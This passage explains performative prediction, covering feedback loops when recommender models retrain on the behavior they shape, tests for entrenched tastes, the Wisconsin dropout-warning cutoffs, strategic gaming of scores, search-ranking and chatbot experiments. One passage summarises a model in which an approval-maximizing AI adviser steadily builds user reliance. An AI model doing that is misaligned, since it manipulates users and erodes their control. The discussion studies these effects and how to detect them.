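Every video's signal is divided by the same number, so the site ranks the videos by signal alone. If b = 3, retraining diverges without regularisation but converges to s with λ = 3. Hardt also proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round has a similar effect. Even if the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, predictions that start at a right angle to the signal are within about 1 degree of it after 44 rounds.

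The ranking can be wrong when feedback differs between videos. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.8, perhaps because it does well only when the site promotes it, and video B has a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.2. The stable predictions are as follows.

| λ | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.11 |

Without a penalty, the stable prediction is s/(1 − b), and the video with half the signal gets twice the score. The scores rank the videos by signal only when λ is above 0.4. If B's signal were 1.1 instead of 2, λ would have to exceed 5.8. Hardt derives the formula for this case and notes that the result need not point in the direction of the signal. His conclusion that the ranking by signal is preserved therefore holds only if feedback is equal for every video or the penalty is large enough to outweigh the differences in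 feedback.

To estimate each video's feedback and signal, a site can apply Hardt's two-round calculation, used earlier for inflation, to three successive predictions for that video. But if the signals drift between rounds, the calculation no longer isolates the feedback.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mix of human text and their own output. Any constant share of fresh human text makes the model converge to the distribution of that text. With 10 per cent fresh text, the remaining error halves about every seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data in a growing pool and adds 10 per cent human text to it each round, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

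This seems to contradict the result of Wei and colleagues, in which one category could hold about 91 per cent of the output with 10 per cent reference data. The results differ because the training data is selected differently. In Hardt's model, the developer trains on a representative sample of the system's output, which adds no new bias. In Wei and colleagues' model, users choose which outputs to keep, and each round amplifies what they already prefer.

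### What is the signal once preferences have moved?

The stable signal is what people would do if the model had no influence. That may be clear enough for video quality, but for tastes it depends on what counts as no influence.

In the narrow-content example, the reward for narrow content minus the reward for varied content is −0.28 + 0.96θ. If no influence means showing only varied content, this difference is −0.28 and favors varied content. If it means showing both kinds equally often, the difference is −0.28 + 0.48 = 0.20 and favors narrow content. The choice of penalty implicitly selects one of these baselines. The earlier penalty, centered on an even mix, leads to θ = 0.69 at λ = 1. With a penalty of θ²/2, centered on varied content, the next θ is max(0, 0.96θ − 0.28), so a site that starts with only narrow content moves to θ = 0.68, 0.37, 0.08 and finally 0.

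Lasting changes cause a further problem. Suppose a site once promoted a series so heavily that users formed a permanent habit of watching it for an extra minute a day. Because the extra minute no longer depends on the deployed model, it counts as part of the signal, both in retraining and in the estimate from three successive predictions. Hardt's theorem then guarantees that retraining will find a taste that the site created. The stable-signal argument gives good reason to expect that regularised retraining will not amplify every early accident, but it cannot separate users' original tastes from those that an earlier policy made permanent.

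### How a site could detect entrenchment

A site cannot detect entrenchment from the retraining data collected under its deployed policy, so it has to collect other evidence. It also needs a way to measure users' tastes because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it observes clicks and not the interests behind them.

One way to detect how the policy changes users is to keep a group of them away from it from the beginning. In the narrow-content example, 80 per cent of ordinary users would have a narrow taste, against 20 per cent of a group that saw only varied content. The site would have to show both groups the same test items to measure this difference. Each held-out user earns it 0.48 per recommendation instead of 0.80, so holding out 1 per cent of users costs 0.4 per cent of earnings. Small shifts require large groups to detect, and a difference between 50 and 51 per cent, measured with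 a sampling error of half a point, requires about 20,000 people in each group.

A group that the site takes off the policy later is less informative, because the policy has already changed its members' tastes. If their tastes drift back, that is evidence of the policy's effect, but the comparison would not detect a permanent change. The main policy may also affect held-out users through friends or video makers, which would lead the site to underestimate the policy's influence.

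Another option is *randomised exposure*, in which the site sometimes ignores its predictions and shows items at random. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if a site's prediction is a smooth, fixed function of a video's features, the site never observes the same kind of video with a different prediction, so it may be unable to separate the effect of the video from the effect of the prediction. It can separate them if it randomises its predictions and records them.

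Outsiders can run such experiments too. In one, researchers used a browser extension to rearrange search results and found that consistently moving the first result down could cut its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. This measures the immediate power to steer people, but detecting entrenched tastes requires a longer test. If the narrow site replaced 5 per cent of its recommendations with varied content, it would lose about 4 per cent of its earnings, and the test would show that varied content earns 0.12, which would seem to confirm the site's policy. To detect the change in tastes, the site would have to randomly assign users to whole policies and keep each user on the same policy until habits had formed.

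A third option is to compare against reference data, such as a survey of tastes from before deployment or a collection of text and images from before people used the model. The main difficulty is collecting the data early and keeping them up to date, since tastes also change for outside reasons. New data have to come from people the system has not influenced, who become harder to find as more people use it.

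Whatever the method, one check at launch is not enough. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser whose user follows a share R of its advice. Each round, a message can raise this share by a fraction c of what remains, while a fraction d of the existing reliance fades:

next R = (1 − d)R + c(1 − R).

If R is 10 per cent at launch, c = 0.1 and d = 0.02, reliance reaches 63 per cent after ten rounds and then approaches 83 per cent. A test that found the adviser's influence to be low at launch would miss this growth. Checking how much each message changes the user's behavior may also miss it, because a message can build reliance even when it recommends what the user would have done anyway.

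The length of the interaction can also determine whether a system makes its users rely on it. In an example that Oberman solves exactly, an adviser that maximizes the user's approval never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and an outside cap on its influence limits how much control the user can lose, but neither measure restores what the user has already lost.

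## Do people respond smoothly enough for the convergence theorems to apply?

The convergence theorems assume that a small change in what an institution deploys causes a proportionally small change in the people it affects. For predictors, the sensitivity ε limits how far people's data move on average per unit of change in the model, and it must be below m/β. For policies, the limits apply to how much rewards and transition probabilities change per unit of change in the occupancy measure, and they are far lower.

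People can break this assumption by responding in jumps, in which case no finite ε exists. They can also respond smoothly but too strongly, so that ε exceeds the limit. Or their response can depend on what they experienced under earlier policies, so that the same policy can produce different data at different times.

Experiments can refute the assumption more easily than they can confirm it. Comparing two policies gives one ratio of change in people to change in policy. A single large ratio proves that ε is large, but even many small ratios don't rule out a larger one for an untested pair of policies.

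### A cutoff in Wisconsin schools

Jumps seem most likely where an institution acts on a cutoff. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each pupil's probability of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using data on about 215,000 pupils scored in eighth grade.

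The system put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each pupil's score. It labeled the pupil high-risk if the whole resulting range was below 0.785, low-risk if the whole range was above, and moderate-risk otherwise. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools look at high-risk pupils first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department also did not systematically record what help pupils received.

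Pupils just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike except for their label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label. The researchers used this comparison, called a *regression discontinuity design*, on pupils within 0.01 of each cutoff in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils | Change in graduation rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
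|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |

A 4.8-point effect would be substantial, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But both intervals include zero, and the researchers concede that the labels may have had no effect.

Farina and Perdomo cite the study as evidence of a discontinuous jump, with pupils above the cutoff much less likely to graduate than those below it, but the study does not support so strong a claim. Across all pupils, nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group, who were above the cutoff, graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. The claim could hold only for pupils right at the cutoff, where the estimated difference is small and uncertain.

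### How averaging smooths a jump

Even if the label abruptly changes a pupil's chances of graduating, the state's graduation rate need not jump when the model changes. About 6 per cent of pupils are in the moderate-risk band, which is about 0.06 wide, so lowering every score by 0.01 would move about 1 per cent of pupils across each cutoff. With the estimated effects, the state's graduation rate would rise by 0.01 × (2.2 + 4.8), or 0.07 percentage points.

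For this kind of change, ε is therefore about 0.07, or 0.19 at the top of both confidence intervals. Both values are below 1, so retraining would contract if the department trained its model with squared error, for which m and β are equal.

Averaging removes the jump, but the response is mild only because the labels have so little effect. If extra help decided every outcome, as in the invented school that helps each pupil whose predicted risk exceeds 1/2, and pupils were spread as evenly around that cutoff as they are in Wisconsin, ε would be 1, which is the limit.

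The smoothing also depends on the model. A uniform shift moves pupils across the cutoff gradually, but if the model had a separate parameter for each pupil, an arbitrarily small change in one parameter could move that pupil across. No finite ε would then exist, even with the same pupils and schools. Averaging also fails if many people have the same score or copy one another, as depositors do in a bank run.

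A comparison at a cutoff can also miss how people respond to the existence of the cutoff. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) examines a scholarship for which students compete on test scores. In one group, winning the scholarship raised later achievement, but the incentive created by the threshold lowered it considerably, so awarding the scholarship this way may have done more harm than good. Among fifth-graders the negative effect was much smaller, perhaps because the threshold discouraged fewer of them. Such effects are less likely in Wisconsin, where school staff look up the scores and pupils do not compete for a label.

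### Gaming a cutoff

People who know the rule may change their data to get a better decision. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines the usual economic assumption that people do this perfectly. Under that assumption, an applicant below a bank's cutoff either raises their score exactly to the cutoff or leaves it alone, because a smaller rise takes effort and gains nothing. The resulting scores have a spike at the cutoff and an empty stretch just below it. The empty stretch remains even if the effort required differs between people or if people respond only approximately.

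Suppose each applicant's score starts out equal to their chance of repaying a loan, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bank wants to accept everyone whose chance is at least 0.5. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get the loan, but this does not change their chance of repaying. If everyone games the rule, a cutoff of 0.7 is stable, because applicants with a chance between 0.5 and 0.7 raise their scores to 0.7 and everyone still below the cutoff has a chance below 0.5.

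Now suppose a few applicants never game their scores. At a cutoff of 0.7, the only applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are honest ones who are good risks, so the bank gains by lowering the cutoff to 0.5. But at 0.5, applicants with a chance between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their scores to the cutoff, and the bank gains by raising it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no cutoff is stable in cases like this, and that retraining oscillates no matter how small the share of honest applicants is.

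The convergence theorem does not apply in this example because the bank counts mistakes, a loss that has no curvature and changes abruptly when the cutoff passes the spike. High sensitivity is not the cause. Raising the cutoff by 0.01 moves the spike by 0.01 and returns a few applicants to their original scores, so ε is only about 0.4. Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an example in which limited sensitivity does not guarantee a stable classifier under this loss.

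They propose a *noisy response* model instead, in which each person aims at a cutoff that is wrong by a random amount. Some people overshoot and others fall short, which spreads out the spike and fills in the gap. Even if some people never game, there is then a locally stable cutoff, meaning one that the bank cannot improve on by a small adjustment. This result does not guarantee that retraining finds the cutoff, and the response becomes steeper as the noise gets smaller.

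Real scores fit the noisy model better. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which show no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, and to Yelp restaurant ratings, which show no significant jump where the site rounds to the next half star. New York's high school exit exams did have jumps at the pass marks, because the teachers who graded them raised scores that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading. These cases suggest that sharp jumps require both exact knowledge of the rule and exact control over the data. Gaming could still be strong, because many people could be gaming imprecisely without producing a visible jump.

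How people game also affects the optimal cutoff. If everyone games perfectly, the bank's best cutoff in the example is 0.7, and applicants with a chance between 0.5 and 0.7 must make an effort to get loans they deserve. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other model of gaming in a broad class leads to a higher optimal cutoff. A bank that wrongly assumes perfect gaming may therefore demand unnecessary effort from good applicants.

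### A field experiment on gaming

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya to test how people game a rule. They built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to the data (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020, an earlier version of the paper). The setup imitates digital lenders, which use phone records to estimate whether a borrower will repay.

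Participants in the experiment earned a reward if the app guessed that they had a high income. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues' summary, those who saw the rule's weights tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see them often changed it in the wrong direction.

The researchers also used the experiment to estimate what it costs people to change each behavior, which comes close to measuring sensitivity. Suppose that changing a behavior by x costs a person cx²/2 and that the rule pays a weight w for each unit of change. The person's best choice is x = w/c, so raising the weight by one unit changes the behavior by a further 1/c. Behaviors with a low c therefore respond strongly, and the response is smooth because the payment has no cutoff. With an estimate of c, a designer can predict the response to untried weights, provided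 the cost formula is right.

Decision rules that accounted for these costs substantially outperformed standard machine learning. Gaming was therefore strong enough to matter in practice, but this comparison does not show whether it was strong enough to stop retraining from converging.

### How far a search engine can move clicks

Platforms can also change what people do without giving them any reason to game. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give the formal definition of performative power, the measure applied earlier to the narrow-content site. Let z(a) be a person's data if the firm takes action a, and let a₀ be its current action. Then

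performative power = max over a of the average over people of E|z(a) − z(a₀)|.

Power measures how far a firm can move people in total, while sensitivity, ε, measures how far they move per unit of change in the model. If the firm's possible models are at most a distance R from its current one, its power is at most εR. A measured power of P therefore implies that ε is at least P/R. Low power does not imply low sensitivity, because a tiny change in the model could cause a response that is small in total but large relative to that change.

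Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power for online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their ordinary searches, mostly on Google, for five months, and analysed 45,625 clicks. Swapping the first two results cut the share of clicks on the original first result from 43 to 24 per cent. Swapping the first and third cut it by 27 percentage points. The 66 per cent drop mentioned in the previous section came from a one-place demotion combined with ads and shopping boxes, on the small share of searches where shopping boxes normally appear.

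These figures put a lower bound on Google's power, since it could make much larger changes. But they don't give a single value for ε. If two results have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the ranking model can swap them and move 19 per cent of the clicks for that search. The average response can still be smooth over many searches with different gaps between scores, as in Wisconsin. Google could also smooth the response by swapping the results at random in a share q of searches, which would lower the first result's share of clicks by 19q percentage points.

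A more basic limitation for performative reinforcement learning is that the experiment measures users' immediate response, which an ordinary Markov decision process already covers. The arrangement of results is the action, and the click is part of the response. The environment map would change only if months of poor rankings made people click differently on the same page, for instance because they no longer trusted the first result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the arrangement of one search has no effect on later searches, and they kept their changes small partly to make this plausible. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google, had to stop after a week because users reacted to the drop in quality.

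In every arrangement, whichever result was at the top received the most clicks on average, so each ranking was close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked results by raw clicks might keep any of these rankings. Google's own order was still better in one respect, because its first result drew more clicks at the top than the other results did when they took its place.

### Five days with a chatbot

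Detecting a slow response requires following the same people over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked participants to discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a survey. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished and passed at least one attention check.

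Several ratings rose from session to session in all three groups.

| Rating | Change per session | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Competence of the chatbot | +0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | 0.12 |
| Uptake of its advice | +0.08 | 0.08 |

Personalisation had little effect on how fast closeness grew. Closeness grew by 0.03 points more per session with the chatbot that had memory (95 per cent interval about −0.03 to 0.09). This result puts an upper bound on how strongly users respond, which few experiments do, but it covers only one pair of chatbots over five days. Other changes in a chatbot may matter more. In an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users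 and found some effects on attachment.

The type of personalisation affected how people felt about human advice. After five days, participants who had used the chatbot with memory or the one without personalisation had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. A company that recorded only ratings of the chatbot would have missed this difference.

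Closeness rose while the chatbot stayed the same, which suggests that people had not finished responding to it, whereas the environment map assumes that they have. Akbulut and colleagues fitted a straight line to the five sessions, so their estimates do not show whether the rise was slowing or where it would end. Every group used a chatbot, so the study also cannot separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

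### Why short experiments can mislead

*When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. If people adjust gradually, as in the earlier habit example, a shorter experiment detects less of their long-run response.

| Old habit remaining after each day | Detected after 5 days | Detected after 5 weeks | Detected after 5 months |
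|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | over 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 30% | 78% |

In the last row, if a five-day experiment measured a sensitivity of 0.1, the long-run sensitivity would be about 2. For a predictor with m = β, the limit is 1, so the five-day measurement would be well within the limit even though the long-run sensitivity is twice the limit.

Short experiments can also overstate a response by measuring only people's first reaction. After the first session, people with the survey-based chatbot reported taking up its advice 0.39 points less than the unpersonalised group did. The difference then shrank by about 0.05 per session, to about 0.19 by the fifth. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already has personal details may seem intrusive at first.

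### Tests for performativity

An institution may first want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that the institution can run before training a model. The institution assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, acts on the prediction, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Like randomised exposure, the coin toss separates the effect of the prediction from that of people's characteristics.

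Suppose the outcome has probability p after one prediction and q after the other. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people the test needs in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²].

Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 190 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 50 to 50.5 per cent takes about 76,800. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small to detect with the available sample *regions of indistinguishability*. Their formula underestimates the number of people needed, because it sets the typical test result exactly at the significance threshold. A test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80 per cent chance of detection requires about twice as many people.

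Randomising would have given a more precise estimate in Wisconsin. The comparison at the high-risk cutoff included 1,888 pupils and had a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the department had assigned the two labels at random to the same number of pupils, with a graduation rate of about 80 per cent, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, and an effect of 4.8 points would probably have been statistically significant. The drawback is that chance, rather than estimated need, would have determined which of these pupils schools looked at first.

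The test assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If the prediction helps some people and harms others equally, the averages stay the same and the test detects no effect. The test also compares only two predictions, so it can show that people respond but not how steeply their response rises between the two predictions.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, address a later stage, when engineers have retrained a model several times on samples and want to know how far it may be from the stable one. Random error in one round changes the model and therefore the next round's data, so errors carry over. If sampling adds an error with variance s² each round and a fraction ρ of the previous error carries over, the variance of the total error settles at s²/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9, this is 5.3 times s², and a conventional 95 per cent interval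 that ignores earlier rounds contains the stable value only about 61 per cent of the time.

To correct for this, Gao and colleagues deploy slightly altered policies and estimate how the probabilities of different data change. This measures the response locally, without a full model of how people behave. But their guarantees assume that the response is smooth and that its sensitivity is limited. If people's behavior jumped between the tested policies and untested ones, the method could produce a confident estimate without revealing the jump.

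### The measurement that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would assign whole policies to groups of users at random and wait for habits to form, as in the test for entrenched tastes. It would need more policies than that test, some almost identical and others far apart, and groups that do not influence one another, such as separate regions. A video site might show one group 10 per cent unfamiliar videos, another 11 per cent, and others 20, 40 and 80 per cent, then show every group the same test items. Comparing how users in the same recorded state respond to the same item would separate changes in the environment from the ordinary effect of showing different videos.

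For each pair of groups, the researchers would divide the difference in response by the difference in policy. If people respond smoothly, this ratio levels off as the policies get closer. If the response jumps at some point between the two policies, the ratio roughly doubles each time the distance between them halves. Finally, the researchers would put all the groups on one policy and see whether their behavior became the same again, to check whether the earlier policies had lasting effects.

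Most real systems probably don't meet the conditions of the theorems for policies. In the example with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, Mandal and Radanović's theorem for linear decision processes requires a transition sensitivity below about 0.00009. Occupancy measures in their scaling can differ by at most about 14, so under that limit even the two most different policies could change the probability that a viewer stays by only about 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1.9 million users per group by Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula. Months of very different recommendations would probably change viewers more than that.

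Retraining may still converge when that condition fails, because the condition is strict enough to cover the worst case. A site can test for contraction more directly by training a new policy on each group's data and checking whether the new policies are closer together than the deployed ones were. In the one-state example with a penalty of λ = 0.04, groups that saw unfamiliar videos 20 and 30 per cent of the time would lead to new policies of 40 and 35 per cent. This halves the distance, so retraining contracts between these two policies. The site can make this comparison without deploying the new policies, but it has to wait until users have adjusted to the old ones.
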